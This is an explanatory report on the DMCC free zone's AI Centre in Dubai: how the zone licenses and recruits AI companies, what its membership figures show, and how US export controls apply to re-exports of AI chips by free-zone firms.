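# The DMCC AI Centre in Dubai: how the free zone recruits AI companies, and the question of chip re-exports

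## What the DMCC free zone is and how it came to open an AI Centre

The Dubai Multi Commodities Centre (DMCC) is a free zone in Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The government authority that runs the zone has the same name. Dubai's government set up DMCC in 2002 to promote trade in commodities, and gold, diamonds and tea are still among its main businesses. The zone covers Jumeirah Lakes Towers (JLT), a district of office and apartment towers, and the newer Uptown Dubai development, and it has more than 26,000 registered companies. In September 2024 DMCC opened an AI Centre, a programme with shared offices for AI and robotics companies. Because so many of the zone's companies trade across borders, US rules on the sale of advanced AI chips, as well as Dubai's own laws, can affect them.

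### Landlord, registrar and licensing authority

A free zone is a district with its own company registrar and business rules, where foreigners may own a company outright. Every emirate has at least one, and Dubai has more than 20, according to *Dubai Free Zone Establishments May Now Obtain Licences to Do Business*, a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (Taylor, Abou Jaoude and colleagues, 2025). The zones differ widely in how far they depart from ordinary Dubai law. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), which also recruits AI companies, has its own courts, its own financial regulator and a legal system modelled on English common law.

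DMCC's present powers come from Law No. 3 of 2020. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues new Law on Dubai Multi Commodities Centre*, DMCC is a public authority under that law. It has its own finances and is attached to the Investment Corporation of Dubai, a state-owned holding company. DMCC builds and manages the zone's infrastructure, writes its rules, issues licences, supervises what companies do and oversees construction.

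As registrar, DMCC has its own company regulations. The current set came into force on 2 January 2020 and replaced the original 2003 regulations, according to Chambers and Partners, a publisher of legal guides. Founders can use DMCC's template for the articles of association (a company's internal rules) as written or change the clauses within limits.

A DMCC company may carry out only the activities listed in its registration permit. A firm licensed to develop software, for example, may not trade in computer hardware unless its licence covers that too. A company may not transfer its licence without DMCC's written permission, and it must identify itself as a free zone company on its contracts, invoices and stationery. DMCC therefore knows, on paper, what line of business each company is in, but the licensing rules alone do not show how closely it checks.

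DMCC is also a property developer and landlord, so the authority that supervises the zone's companies has a commercial interest in attracting more of them. JLT alone has 87 towers on 200 hectares. In Uptown Dubai, DMCC built the 79-floor Uptown Tower, its headquarters, and in 2025 construction began on two more commercial towers with 62,000 square metres of office, restaurant and retail space.

### Where a DMCC company may do business

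Free zone companies can usually deal with one another and with customers outside the UAE. Until recently, they were mostly barred from operating in the rest of Dubai, which lawyers call "onshore" and officials call the mainland. Taylor and colleagues describe a traditional ban on having an office there or doing business with anyone based there. They add that it was never very clear whether incidental work outside the zone was lawful.

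Executive Council Resolution No. 11 of 2025, in force since 21 March 2025, gave free zone companies a legal way into the mainland. They need permission from Dubai's Department of Economy and Tourism, which can grant it in one of three forms:

- a one-year licence for a branch with premises on the mainland;
- a one-year licence for a branch that keeps its headquarters in the free zone and needs no mainland premises;
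- a six-month permit for particular activities on an official list.

The branch without mainland premises costs AED 10,000 a year (about $2,700) and the permit costs AED 5,000, according to *Dubai's Game-Changer*, a note from CMS, another law firm. Renewing the permit twice a year therefore costs as much as the branch.

The permit is probably the most relevant of these for a small AI company. According to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Launches Free Zone Mainland Operating Permit to Unlock New Growth*, its first phase covers technology, consultancy, design, professional services and trading. Holders can use their existing staff and bid for government contracts that were previously open only to mainland companies. They must pay 9% corporate tax on their mainland revenue and keep separate accounts for it. This is a change for DMCC businesses, which the 2020 law exempts from all taxes for 50 years.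 Taylor and colleagues expected the federal corporate tax to reach only the mainland part of a free zone company's business, but they advised clients to confirm this with the tax authorities.

The resolution applies only to Dubai, so a DMCC company that wants to operate in Abu Dhabi still has to meet that emirate's requirements. Companies that were already working on the mainland had a year to comply with it, which the department can extend by another year. The department and the free zone authority jointly oversee audits and inspections of free zone companies that work on the mainland, according to China Briefing's *Dubai's Executive Council Resolution on Free Zone Integration with the Mainland*.

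None of this restricts a DMCC company's business abroad, but foreign law may. The 2020 law provides customs and tax exemptions for goods that companies store in DMCC and then re-export, which is an ordinary part of the commodities trade. US goods are also subject to export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls, and its regulations cover US-origin items anywhere in the world. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a re-export as the shipment of an item under these regulations from one foreign country to another. The Entity List is the BIS list of companies and people who may receive US-controlled goods only under licence.

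Under US law, a DMCC company that ships a US-origin chip from Dubai to another country is re-exporting it, even if no American takes part in the sale. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a national of a third country also counts as a re-export, even if nothing leaves Dubai. Many re-exports need no licence. Whether one is needed depends on the item, the destination and the recipient, according to BIS's *Guidance to the Commerce Department's Reexport Controls*.

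### From 28 companies to more than 26,000

DMCC had 28 member companies in 2003, according to *Ahmed Bin Sulayem*, DMCC's official biography of its executive chairman. A member company is any company that DMCC registers and licenses, from a multinational to a one-person consultancy.

DMCC grew slowly at first. In the 2014 article *From near bankruptcy to Dubai's largest free zone*, Ahmed bin Sulayem recalled that four years earlier DMCC had fewer than 3,000 members and was "almost bankrupt". A recruitment drive followed. *DMCC now largest free trade zone in the UAE* (Castro, 2013) reported bin Sulayem's announcement that by September 2013 DMCC had 7,330 companies, was signing up about 200 a month, and had overtaken Jebel Ali as the largest free zone in the UAE. The 10,000th company joined in April 2015. Membership passed 20,000 in 2021, according to TRENDS MENA's *2021 best-ever year for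 DMCC, 2485 companies attracted to Dubai*, and 26,000 in 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *DMCC reports strong 2025 growth, welcomes over 2,300 companies*.

The yearly figures do not show DMCC growing faster and faster, although the totals suggest it. In 2025, 2,300 companies joined, or about 190 a month, slightly below the pace of 2013. The best year was 2022, when 3,049 companies joined, according to Dubai Media Office's *DMCC Attracts 3,049 Businesses to Dubai in 2022*. Another 2,692 joined in 2023.

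Companies also leave DMCC. About 8,000 joined in 2022, 2023 and 2025 combined, but total membership rose by only about 6,000 between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025. About 2,000 companies must therefore have left, and more when those that joined in 2024 are counted. In DMCC's *Annual Report 2025*, bin Sulayem set a goal of doubling membership "in the years ahead". At the 2025 rate of registration, that would take more than eleven years even if no company left, which may help explain why DMCC keeps looking for new sectors to recruit from.

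Technology is now DMCC's largest sector, with more than 4,000 companies in the results for 2025, ahead of energy with more than 3,600. Dayanand's *DMCC crosses 26,000 firms as tech overtakes commodities in 2025* describes this as technology overtaking commodities. That seems too strong, because DMCC published no total for commodities as a whole and technology companies are only about 15% of its members.

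The speed of the latest rise is also hard to interpret. DMCC counted just over 3,300 technology companies in the middle of 2025, according to Arabian Business' *Dubai free zone DMCC attracts 1,100 new companies in H1 2025*, and bin Sulayem put the number at over 3,400 in October. DMCC reported more than 4,000 in the results it published the following April. Since the whole zone was gaining fewer than 200 companies a month, either technology firms made up around half of all newcomers or DMCC had begun to count some existing members as technology companies. The second explanation seems at least as likely. DMCC's centres for crypto, AI and gaming together account for a little over 1,000 companies, so most technology companies in the zone are outside them.

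In DMCC's *Annual Report 2024*, bin Sulayem put the free zone's contribution at 15% of Dubai's annual foreign direct investment and 7% of its GDP. DMCC repeated both figures in mid-2025. For 2023 it had claimed 11% of foreign investment, according to Dubai Media Office's *DMCC Closes Second Most Successful Year On Record*. The percentages are best treated as DMCC's own estimates, because bin Sulayem offered no calculation with the newer figures and it is not obvious how to attribute a share of GDP to a free zone. The result depends on how much of its companies' business takes place in Dubai.

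### The opening of the AI Centre

DMCC had used dedicated centres to recruit companies well before it turned to AI. It has one for coffee and one for tea, and it opened a Crypto Centre for cryptocurrency and blockchain companies in 2021 and a Gaming Centre in 2023. In 2025 it announced programmes for private wealth, quantum technology, honey and saffron, and in July 2026 it launched one for cybersecurity, according to *دبي للسلع المتعددة" يطلق "دي إم سي سي سايبر" كمنظومة متخصصة* (2026), a report in the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan. The AI Centre is best understood as one of these recruitment efforts, not as a research institute or a regulator.

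DMCC seems to have first mentioned the AI Centre publicly in February 2024, when it announced a partnership with an AI company and said it would launch the centre later that year, according to Dubai Media Office's *DMCC-Qx Lab AI partnership to advance groundbreaking hybrid generative ai solutions*. The formal announcement came in May, and the centre opened on 10 September 2024 with an event in Uptown Tower, according to Combs's *New AI Centre opens at DMCC* in the newspaper The National. It occupies two floors of the tower, next to the crypto and gaming centres, and has co-working space, meeting rooms and a showroom for AI products. On the day of the launch, DMCC counted more than 50 AI and robotics companies already in the zone.

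Bin Sulayem told the guests, "We're not running an AI company, we're supporting an AI community." DMCC promised members access to investors, accelerator programmes (short mentoring and support courses for start-ups), training and networking events. It said it aimed to promote "pragmatic" uses of AI that could spread across the Middle East and North Africa. Bin Sulayem also spoke of a "multiplier effect" that he said would benefit DMCC's other members, as traders and other businesses in the zone became customers of the AI companies. Khaleej Times' *Dubai* (2024) reported a more ambitious remark he made to reporters the same day, "We are planning to be the next AI hub."

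At the launch, Khalfan Belhoul, chief executive of the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body that promotes new technology, called the centre a milestone towards the UAE's goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2031. That goal comes from the *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, which grew out of a policy the government launched in October 2017. The first of the strategy's eight objectives is to build a reputation as an "AI destination", in competition with cities such as Boston, London, Shenzhen and Toronto. Another objective includes an incentive scheme for overseas AI companies. The government estimated that AI could add AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) to the country's output, assuming every industry automates as fully as it can.

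A free zone programme that brings in foreign AI companies clearly fits the first of those objectives, but the connection appears loose. In its launch announcement, DMCC mentioned no funding from the national strategy and no target the centre had to meet under it.

The AI Centre is separate from the similarly named Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which the emirate's crown prince launched in June 2023 and which helps government departments use AI. That centre initially planned to train 1,000 employees from more than 30 government entities, run dozens of pilot projects and support more than 20 technology start-ups, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence*. Four public bodies oversee it, including Belhoul's Dubai Future Foundation and the emirate's electricity and water authority, but not DMCC.

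## How DMCC recruits and licenses AI companies

An AI start-up joins DMCC through the same online application as a tea trader or a management consultancy. The main difference is that an AI start-up can buy a package that combines a licence with a shared desk in the AI Centre at a reduced price. DMCC had already sold a similar package to cryptocurrency companies, and it recruits AI companies in much the same way.

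### From first contact to licence

Founders can answer a few questions on DMCC's website to get a price and a login, or contact its setup staff. Some pay a consultant to apply for them, although DMCC tells applicants they do not need one.

The founders then choose what the company will be licensed to do. DMCC has four types of licence (service, trading, commercial and industrial) and more than 1,000 approved activities. Its guide to licences places AI under technology, alongside software development and cybersecurity. According to Prajapati's *How to Start an AI Company in Dubai, UAE*, a guide from a company-formation firm, the UAE has no standalone AI licence, and AI companies use existing IT and technology activities. An AI licence from DMCC therefore seems to be an ordinary trade licence that names an AI activity, although the AI Centre's web page, DMCC's *Artificial intelligence*, advertises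 "specialised AI licence activities".

For individual founders, DMCC's *Company Formation* (2024) describes three stages before the licence:

1. **Pre-approval, five to seven working days.** The founders propose three company names, select their activities and a bank, and upload passports and proof of home address. They also enter each shareholder's recent business experience. DMCC reserves a name and carries out a compliance review.
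2. **Registration, two to three working days.** The founders pay, and a DMCC employee checks the signatories against their passports on a video call. They sign the company's articles of association electronically.
3. **Licensing, two to three working days.** The founders submit a lease or desk agreement, and DMCC issues the licence. Companies that take one of DMCC's ordinary shared desks can often skip this stage.

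DMCC says the whole process takes about ten working days, and founders can complete it from abroad. Anyone who wants a residence visa must still travel to the UAE for a medical test and biometric registration. The AI Centre package does not include a visa, and DMCC cannot guarantee one because the federal authorities run their own security checks. DMCC's *Terms and Conditions for Quarter Three of 2026 Discount Offer* (2026) allows it to reject a company's application if the applicant fails to obtain a visa.

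Opening a bank account may take much longer than getting the licence. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2025* (2025), UAE banks apply strict compliance checks, and opening an account sometimes takes up to a year. DMCC gives companies with less than AED 500,000 in share capital six months from licensing to show that they have deposited that capital. A slow bank could therefore make a new company miss the deadline.

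### Price, renewal and tax

The AI Centre package costs AED 31,000 (about $8,400) including VAT, according to DMCC, and the Crypto Centre and Gaming Centre packages cost the same. DMCC cut all three to AED 27,900 for applications made between 30 June and 31 August 2026. Members get a licence, a time-share desk, internet access, use of the meeting rooms and admission to events.

The standard fees in DMCC's *How Much Does it Cost to Set Up a Company In Dubai?* total AED 34,185 without a desk. They cover the application, registration, articles of association, first-year licence and the establishment card a company needs to sponsor visas. DMCC estimates that office space in Dubai costs a start-up another AED 15,000 to 20,000 a year. The package therefore saves a company that wants a desk roughly AED 18,000 to 23,000 in its first year.

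Members also get 50% off their second-year renewal fees, but the second-year price is probably not half of AED 31,000. DMCC's AI Centre pages don't list that price. The closest guide is DMCC's *Terms and Conditions* (2023) for the Crypto Centre package, which had the same renewal discount. Crypto companies paid AED 32,851 in their first year, after a 70% discount on set-up fees, and AED 30,795 in their second, after the 50% renewal discount.

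The bill barely fell, most likely because the discounts applied to DMCC's licensing fees but not to the desk. A desk charge of about AED 20,000 would roughly explain both prices. If the AI Centre package works the same way, members will probably pay nearly as much in the second year as in the first. Crypto companies that moved out of the centre during the second year had to pay full standard renewal fees. After the second year, an AI company would presumably pay ordinary prices. DMCC says its basic one-year renewal package, with a desk and one visa, costs AED 35,564.

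The tax position is less clear. DMCC does not list a tax rate in the package, and the 50-year exemption in the 2020 law predates the federal corporate tax. The zero rate in free zones covers only "qualifying revenue", according to *AI and Technology Business Setup Dubai*, a guide from The Vista Corp, another firm that helps clients set up companies. If that is right, an AI company could owe tax on some of its income even if it does no business on the mainland, which is more tax than the lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb expected. The guide is weak evidence, but it gives start-ups reason to doubt that all their revenue will be tax-free. Dubai Chambers' *Corporate Service Providers* includes a promotional offer for the AI Centre with free tax clinics.

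### What DMCC checks

DMCC mainly checks who owns a company, what it plans to do and where it has its registered address. Companies must identify everyone who owns or controls 25% or more of the business, and update this information when it changes. Under DMCC's *Company Formation Application Subsidiary*, a subsidiary declares these owners layer by layer, up to the people who ultimately own it. An investor with 20% of the parent company would not be declared unless they had control in some other way.

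An address in the zone is weak evidence of where a company works. DMCC's standard shared desk comes with four hours of use a week. The cheapest shared desk came with one hour a month under DMCC's *Terms and Conditions Basic Biz Package* (2023). Holding companies and special purpose vehicles (companies set up to hold particular assets) need no office lease, according to Dubai Media Office's *DMCC unveils new SPV and Holding Company licenses*. DMCC tells applicants that many members run their businesses remotely.

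Most companies renew their licences every year, although some can renew for two, three or five years at once. DMCC's *Request for Licence Renewal* (2025) requires a valid lease, any compulsory insurance and, for subsidiaries, proof that the parent company is in good standing. Companies with regulated activities also need a current letter of approval from their regulator.

DMCC does not ask about a company's AI models, training data or computing hardware in its application or renewal guidelines. It reserves the right to request further documents at any stage, so it may question some applicants about these things, but it does not appear to have a routine technical review. The licence shows that identifiable people have registered a company with a stated line of business, but not that the company has a working AI product or that anyone has tested one for safety.

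According to Prajapati, AI companies in the zone also have duties under the UAE's federal data protection law, which covers personal data whether or not a company uses AI. DIFC goes further, with its own rules for AI systems that process personal data. Companies that deploy or operate such systems must keep a register of their uses, recording whether they make automated decisions and which third parties receive personal data, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The systems must also bring in a human where the processing may have unfair or discriminatory results. DMCC's published licensing requirements include no equivalent, so the same start-up could face more specific AI rules in DIFC than in DMCC.

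### The Crypto Centre as the model

DMCC set up the Crypto Centre in 2021 with CV Labs, a Swiss company that supports blockchain start-ups. In Dubai Media Office's *DMCC launches crypto centre*, CV Labs' founder said the company would develop and manage the programme with DMCC, offering start-ups advice, training and investment opportunities.

DMCC's Crypto Centre had more than 700 companies by mid-2025, 38% more than a year earlier, according to Dubai Media Office's *DMCC Welcomes Over 1,100 Companies in H1 2025, Crosses 700 Crypto Members* (2025). That implies about 510 in mid-2024. Its growth since mid-2025 is harder to follow because the later figure combines it with the gaming and AI centres. The three centres together had almost 1,000 companies in mid-2025 and "more than 1,000" in April 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *DMCC tops 26,000 firms as tech, commodities, finance drive record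 expansion* (2026). Unless DMCC rounded down heavily, they grew much more slowly over those months than the Crypto Centre had the year before.

The AI Centre follows this model closely. DMCC's 2026 terms place all three centres on the 12th floor of Uptown Tower, although DMCC announced two floors when it launched the AI Centre. One senior director, Belal Jassoma, oversees crypto, gaming and AI, according to a 2025 DMCC fact sheet. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, promised AED 500,000 (about $136,000) to support new crypto businesses at the Crypto Centre, according to Dubai Media Office's *DMCC welcomes global crypto giant Bybit as an ecosystem partner*.

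Under the 2023 terms, a company needed a licence for at least one of seven listed activities, such as blockchain software development or crypto mining, to get the Crypto Centre package. Most of these could be combined with more general activities, including IT infrastructure and the programming of electronic chips, so a company could count as a crypto business and still do a good deal of other work.

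Crypto and AI differ most in how they are regulated. Dubai has a dedicated crypto regulator, the Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA). Exchanges, brokers and companies that hold crypto for customers need a VARA licence as well as one from DMCC, according to *DMCC crypto licence cost* by ArxSetup, which sells company-formation services. ArxSetup puts the cost of the VARA licence at $500,000 to $2 million.

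AI appears to have no equivalent regulator in Dubai. DMCC's guide to licences warns that crypto activities are "subject to regulatory approvals" but gives no such warning about AI. An AI company in healthcare or finance may still need approval from that field's regulator, but one that sells a general-purpose chatbot or writing tool probably does not. Such a company can start trading more quickly and cheaply than a crypto exchange, but no specialist authority examines its product first.

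### How DMCC finds new members

DMCC recruits abroad through roadshows called Made For Trade Live, and China is one of its main markets. In early 2025 it held events in Beijing and Shenzhen and signed agreements with two Beijing organisations to promote trade and introduce companies to each other. At the time, it had more than 950 Chinese members, according to Dubai Media Office's *DMCC signs key partnerships in Beijing to deepen UAE-China business connectivity* (2025).

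By October 2025 DMCC had over 1,000 Chinese companies, up more than 16% in a year, according to Dubai Media Office's *DMCC announces 1,000 Chinese companies milestone driven by tech growth*. DMCC announced the figure at the end of a second tour that covered Shanghai, Suzhou and Hangzhou, where it briefed more than 750 business leaders on AI, blockchain and other sectors. It did not report how many of them later registered a company.

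DMCC's own figures do not support its claim that the growth in its Chinese membership came largely from companies in AI, blockchain and digital infrastructure. The annual growth rates it reported imply that Chinese membership roughly doubled after the end of 2021, an increase of nearly 500 companies. Only about 135 of its Chinese members were technology companies. Even if all of them had joined during those years, they would account for little more than a quarter of the increase. DMCC gave no separate number for Chinese AI companies.

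DMCC also relies on intermediaries. Hawksford, a corporate services company, is its sales partner in Singapore. DMCC tells applicants that they do not need consultants, but it pays consultants commission for successful registrations. Dubai Media Office's *DMCC Launches Targeted Business Acceleration Initiatives for Companies* describes a package of measures that included an increase in those payments. The Dubai Chambers offer for the AI Centre includes a waiver of AED 6,000 in fees for fast-track setup.

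For the AI Centre, DMCC recruited partners to provide services to members. At the launch it named Builder.ai, an app developer, and AGCC, a UAE-based company that would run accelerator and market-entry programmes. It added IBM Consulting two months later. DMCC (2024) said that it and IBM "will explore" mentoring, seminars, conferences and hackathons. By 2025 DMCC stated in its fact sheet that IBM "supports members" with mentoring and guidance, but it named no programme and no company that had received this help. It was similarly general about AGCC's accelerators.

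The start-up competition is better documented. At the launch, DMCC announced that it would hold a contest with AGCC at the Expand North Star technology fair in October 2024, with $100,000 in prizes for AI projects on sustainability. In November, DMCC reported that three winners had shared the full amount. This is reasonable evidence that DMCC paid the prizes, but its announcement did not name the winners or say whether any of them set up in the zone.

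AI Centre members can also use shared offices in 12 cities abroad, from San Francisco to Ho Chi Minh City. The offices belong to three partners: CV Labs, Solana Shipyard and Unicorn Factory Lisboa. The first two come from the blockchain industry, so this benefit seems to come from the Crypto Centre too. DMCC has listed the locations but has not reported how many AI companies use them. In January 2025, DMCC announced plans for an "AI innovation floor" as part of a 17-storey Crypto Tower in JLT.

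DMCC says its cybersecurity programme, DMCC Cyber, started in July 2026 with more than 200 companies. These companies were already in the zone, so the figure does not measure new recruitment. DMCC also created an umbrella brand, DMCC Tech, for its cyber, AI, crypto and gaming programmes, with quantum technology to follow. Al Bayan named the security company CrowdStrike and the accountancy firm PwC among the companies under that brand.

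## Which AI companies have joined and what the numbers show

DMCC's AI Centre had 159 companies at the end of 2025, about 0.6% of the free zone's members. They range from small start-ups to offices of large hardware makers such as the US chip designer AMD. DMCC has published nothing to suggest that any of them trains large AI models or runs a data centre in the zone.

### From "over 50" to 159

The 50 or more companies that DMCC counted at the AI Centre's launch in September 2024 were already in the zone, so the centre had not recruited them. Less than two months later, Dubai Media Office's *DMCC AI centre collaborates with IBM Consulting* (2024) described the centre as "now housing almost 60 companies", an increase of 20% since the launch. A 20% rise to almost 60 implies a starting point of about 50, so DMCC seems to have counted the earlier arrivals as the centre's own members from the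 start.

| Date | Companies | What DMCC counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | over 50 | AI and robotics companies already in the zone |
| November 2024 | almost 60 | companies in the AI Centre |
| July 2025 | over 100 | AI Centre members |
| End of 2025 | 159 | AI Centre companies |

The July 2025 figure comes from a fact sheet in which DMCC gave its total membership as more than 25,000, so the AI Centre then accounted for about 0.4% of members. Even at the end of 2025, the centre's members made up less than 4% of the zone's technology companies.

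In its annual report, DMCC described 77 of the 159 companies as new in 2025. The centre must therefore have had at least 82 members at the end of 2024, although it had fewer than 60 in early November. Either more than 20 companies joined in the last weeks of the year, a much faster rate than before, or DMCC added some of its existing member companies to the count. If all 77 were new to the zone, they made up about 3% of the companies that joined DMCC in 2025.

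The count of 159 appears to be the latest available. When DMCC placed the centre under its DMCC Tech brand in July 2026, Al Bayan reported a figure for cybersecurity companies but no new one for AI.

### The companies DMCC names

DMCC does not appear to publish a full list of AI Centre members. Its web page on AI shows 13 company logos: AMD, Audit AI, Autel, BookBI, Connect Earth, Dubotics, E80, HCloud, Hikvision, JetTrain, NRTC, Supervity and Vortexa. The annual report adds three from 2025: JetBrains, Perception Labs and Qala AI.

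The best-known members have their headquarters elsewhere. Hikvision is a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, and Autel Robotics is a Chinese drone maker. Vortexa, a London company, tracks oil and gas shipments, so DMCC's energy traders are natural customers. JetBrains makes tools for programmers. DMCC does not explain what any of these companies does in Dubai, but they seem most likely to handle sales and customer support for the region.

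DMCC calls Perception Labs, Qala AI and BookBI start-ups. QX Lab AI, which DMCC named as a member at the launch, is the clearest case of an AI developer with its headquarters in Dubai. In its fact sheet, DMCC calls the centre a hub for research and development with "pioneering projects", but does not name a project or a research laboratory.

The centre's shared offices could not house the thousands of specialised chips used to train the largest models. A member could rent computing power elsewhere, and a small company can build a product on another developer's model without owning any AI chips. The AI Centre therefore probably does not hold a large stock of advanced chips, though DMCC companies could still trade in them.

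### Builder.ai and QX Lab AI

Builder.ai, the app developer that DMCC named as a partner at the launch, was based in the zone. In November 2024, DMCC still listed it among the partners that "have provided support services" to members, but DMCC did not report how many members had used those services.

Builder.ai became insolvent in May 2025. DMCC's fact sheet two months later named only AGCC and IBM as partners and did not mention Builder.ai. A later version of DMCC's *AI Centre* web page lists AGCC, IBM, Discovered and JetBrains. DMCC has also worked with Google on a start-up competition, whose three winners shared $70,000 in 2025.

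The failure of Builder.ai, a DMCC partner, shows that being chosen as a partner is not good evidence of a company's financial health. Builder.ai also had well-known investors, so this one failure does not show that the programme is weak.

QX Lab AI made much larger claims. In February 2024, Dubai Media Office announced that the company aimed to become "the first AGI company in the world" to use 372 billion parameters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model with many of them is not necessarily capable, let alone AGI. The announcement included no test results. It also referred to "accessing" the parameters, so it is unclear whether QX Lab AI had trained such a model itself.

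DMCC has published little follow-up. It named QX Lab AI and Laipic among its AI companies at the September 2024 launch, but neither company's logo is on the current web page. This is weak evidence that they have left, because the page shows only 13 members and also omits Perception Labs and Qala AI, which joined in 2025. DMCC publicised an ambitious technical claim and has not shown that QX Lab AI met it.

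### Hikvision and Autel Robotics

Hikvision has been on the US Entity List since October 2019. The Commerce Department added it and 27 other Chinese organisations, saying all 28 were "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, according to ITPro's *US blacklists Chinese surveillance firms over Uyghur Muslim abuse*. Hikvision opposed the decision and said it respected human rights.

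Suppliers can apply for a licence to sell to Hikvision, although ITPro described the listing as a ban on trade with US companies. The listing does not stop Hikvision from opening an office in Dubai, or DMCC from registering one. DMCC has promoted Hikvision as a member since the launch without mentioning the listing.

DMCC membership says little about a company's position under US law. AMD and Hikvision appear on the same DMCC web page, but AMD designs some of the chips that the US controls, and a company in Dubai would need a licence to supply one to Hikvision, even if the two had neighbouring offices. DMCC's material contains no sign that anyone has supplied Hikvision with these chips.

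The US Defense Department added Autel Robotics to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. That list is separate from the Entity List and mainly affects the department's own purchasing. Exporters do not need a licence to supply a company just because it is on the list.

### Why DIFC's numbers look so much larger

Judging by reported figures, DIFC's Dubai AI Campus has about three times as many companies as DMCC's AI Centre. The campus reached a target of 500 companies two years early, and DIFC now wants 1,000 AI companies and 5,000 jobs in the AI economy by 2030, according to Sky News Arabia's *دبي المالي العالمي" يستهدف الوصول إلى 1000 شركة للذكاء الاصطناعي بحلول 2030* (2026).

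DIFC also uses a broader figure for companies in "AI, fintech and innovation", which was more than 2,000 in November 2026, according to Emarat Al Youm's *2000 شركة ذكاء اصطناعي وتكنولوجيا مالية في «دبي المالي العالمي»* (2026). This group includes payment companies and other financial technology businesses, so the figure is not a count of AI companies. The whole group grew by nearly 500 companies in a year, as Al Bayan's *«دبي المالي العالمي» يستقطب 2200 شركة جديدة خلال 9 أشهر* (2026) reported, but this is not the number of companies on the AI campus.

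DMCC's figure of 159, by contrast, covers only the members of one programme. The zone's 4,000 technology companies may include many more AI companies, since a company can hold an AI licence without joining the centre. DMCC also includes robotics companies and hardware makers, and it publishes its counts without defining an AI company. A fair comparison would apply one definition to both registers, but neither free zone has published one.

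DIFC probably has the larger group of AI companies, given the size of the gap, but it is harder to judge whether it has more AI activity. Its 2030 targets work out at five jobs per company, which suggests that DIFC expects most of them to be small. Semafor's *Dubai business hub tops 10,000 companies* (2026) similarly notes that DIFC's total of 10,018 active companies does not show the scale of their operations.

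### Registrations during the Iran war

The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, raised doubts about the Gulf as a safe place to do business. In June, Bin Sulayem said of DMCC registrations, "There was one dip for two days and then it just continued," according to MEXC's *‘War opened doors for us’, says Dubai trade chief* (2026), a news article reposted by a cryptocurrency exchange. He added that companies were deliberately moving to Dubai from the UK, the rest of Europe and India.

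Membership did keep rising. DMCC had nearly 27,000 companies by the middle of the year, according to Semafor's *Dubai free zone looks to expand with focus on food security*, up from just over 26,000 at the end of 2025. DMCC has also reported growth in its largest foreign communities and several of its target markets:

- Indian companies rose 9% to more than 4,080 in the year to August, according to TradeArabia's *Indian companies in Dubai business district top 4,080, says DMCC* (2026).
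- Chinese companies rose 9.4% in the year to September and still numbered "more than 1,000", according to Al Bayan's *«دبي للسلع المتعددة»: 9.4 % نمو سنوي في عدد الشركات الصين* (2026).
- British companies rose 7.7% to 2,258 in the year to September, according to Al Bayan's *2258 شركة بريطانية في «دبي للسلع المتعددة» بنمو 7.7 % خلال عام* (2026).
- US companies rose 6.5% to 740 in the year to November, according to Al Bayan's *740 شركة أمريكية في «دبي للسلع» بنمو 6.5% خلال 12 شهرا* (2026).

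These figures make a collapse in registrations very unlikely, but registrations could still have slowed, because each figure covers a full year, including three to six months before the war. Chinese membership grew by more than 16% in the year to October 2025, so its growth has since slowed considerably, though not necessarily because of the war.

Bin Sulayem's statement that DMCC registers "up to 17 companies a day" does not settle the question either, because 17 is probably a peak. The 2025 total averages about nine per working day. Comparing the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, for which Dubai Media Office reported more than 1,100 new companies, would be a better test, but DMCC does not appear to have published the 2026 figure.

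DIFC's figures are more detailed. It registered 775 new companies in the first quarter of 2026, 62% more than a year earlier, according to Finance Middle East (2026). It registered 258 of them in March, almost exactly the monthly average for January and February. The war had no visible effect on registrations in its first full month, perhaps because many of those companies had applied before it started.

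Growth seems to have slowed after that. Al Bayan reported more than 2,200 new companies for the first nine months of 2026, an increase of 26%. If DIFC counted the same way both times, registrations from April to September were only about 12% higher than a year earlier. The war is only one possible reason for the slowdown.

None of these numbers is specific to AI. DMCC has not published how many AI companies joined, left or postponed a move during the war. Since founders can register from abroad, a new registration does not mean anyone moved to Dubai.

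### Staff, revenue and departures

DMCC does not publish AI Centre members' revenue, the investment they have raised or how many people they employ in Dubai. AMD and a founder with a time-share desk each count as one company. The membership figures therefore show how many AI companies have registered but are a poor guide to how much AI work takes place in the zone.

The figures also leave out departures, which can matter, as DMCC's older centres show. In February 2024, Dubai Media Office reported that the Crypto Centre had over 600 companies and the Gaming Centre over 100. At the end of 2025, the Crypto Centre had just over 750, including 180 that were new that year, and the Gaming Centre had 152, including 58 new ones. Excluding the newcomers leaves about 570 crypto companies and 94 gaming companies, fewer than in early 2024. Unless DMCC changed how it counts, dozens of companies must have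 left the two centres.

The AI Centre is too new for the same calculation. Companies that bought its package at launch began to face ordinary renewal prices only in autumn 2026. Membership at the end of 2026 will first indicate how many of them think a DMCC licence is worth the full price.

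## Whether Dubai free-zone companies are a channel for re-exporting AI chips

A Dubai free-zone company could, in principle, buy advanced AI chips and pass them to someone the United States would not have allowed to have them. This is called diversion, which means moving controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared or permitted. A chip supplier can learn from a DMCC registration that a company exists and who its main owners are, but not who will use the goods it buys.

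Company registers in most countries have the same limitation. This limitation gives suppliers good reason to check their customers, but it is not evidence that anyone in Dubai has diverted chips.

### The July 2026 rule and Supplement No. 8

Since 10 July 2026, certain recipients in the UAE have been able to receive advanced AI chips without a US licence. Everyone else in the country still needs one. BIS set out the change in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The approved recipients are on a new list, Supplement No. 8, which has three parts:

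- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces;
- G42, an AI company with its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, and Core42, its cloud-computing subsidiary;
- eight US companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries.

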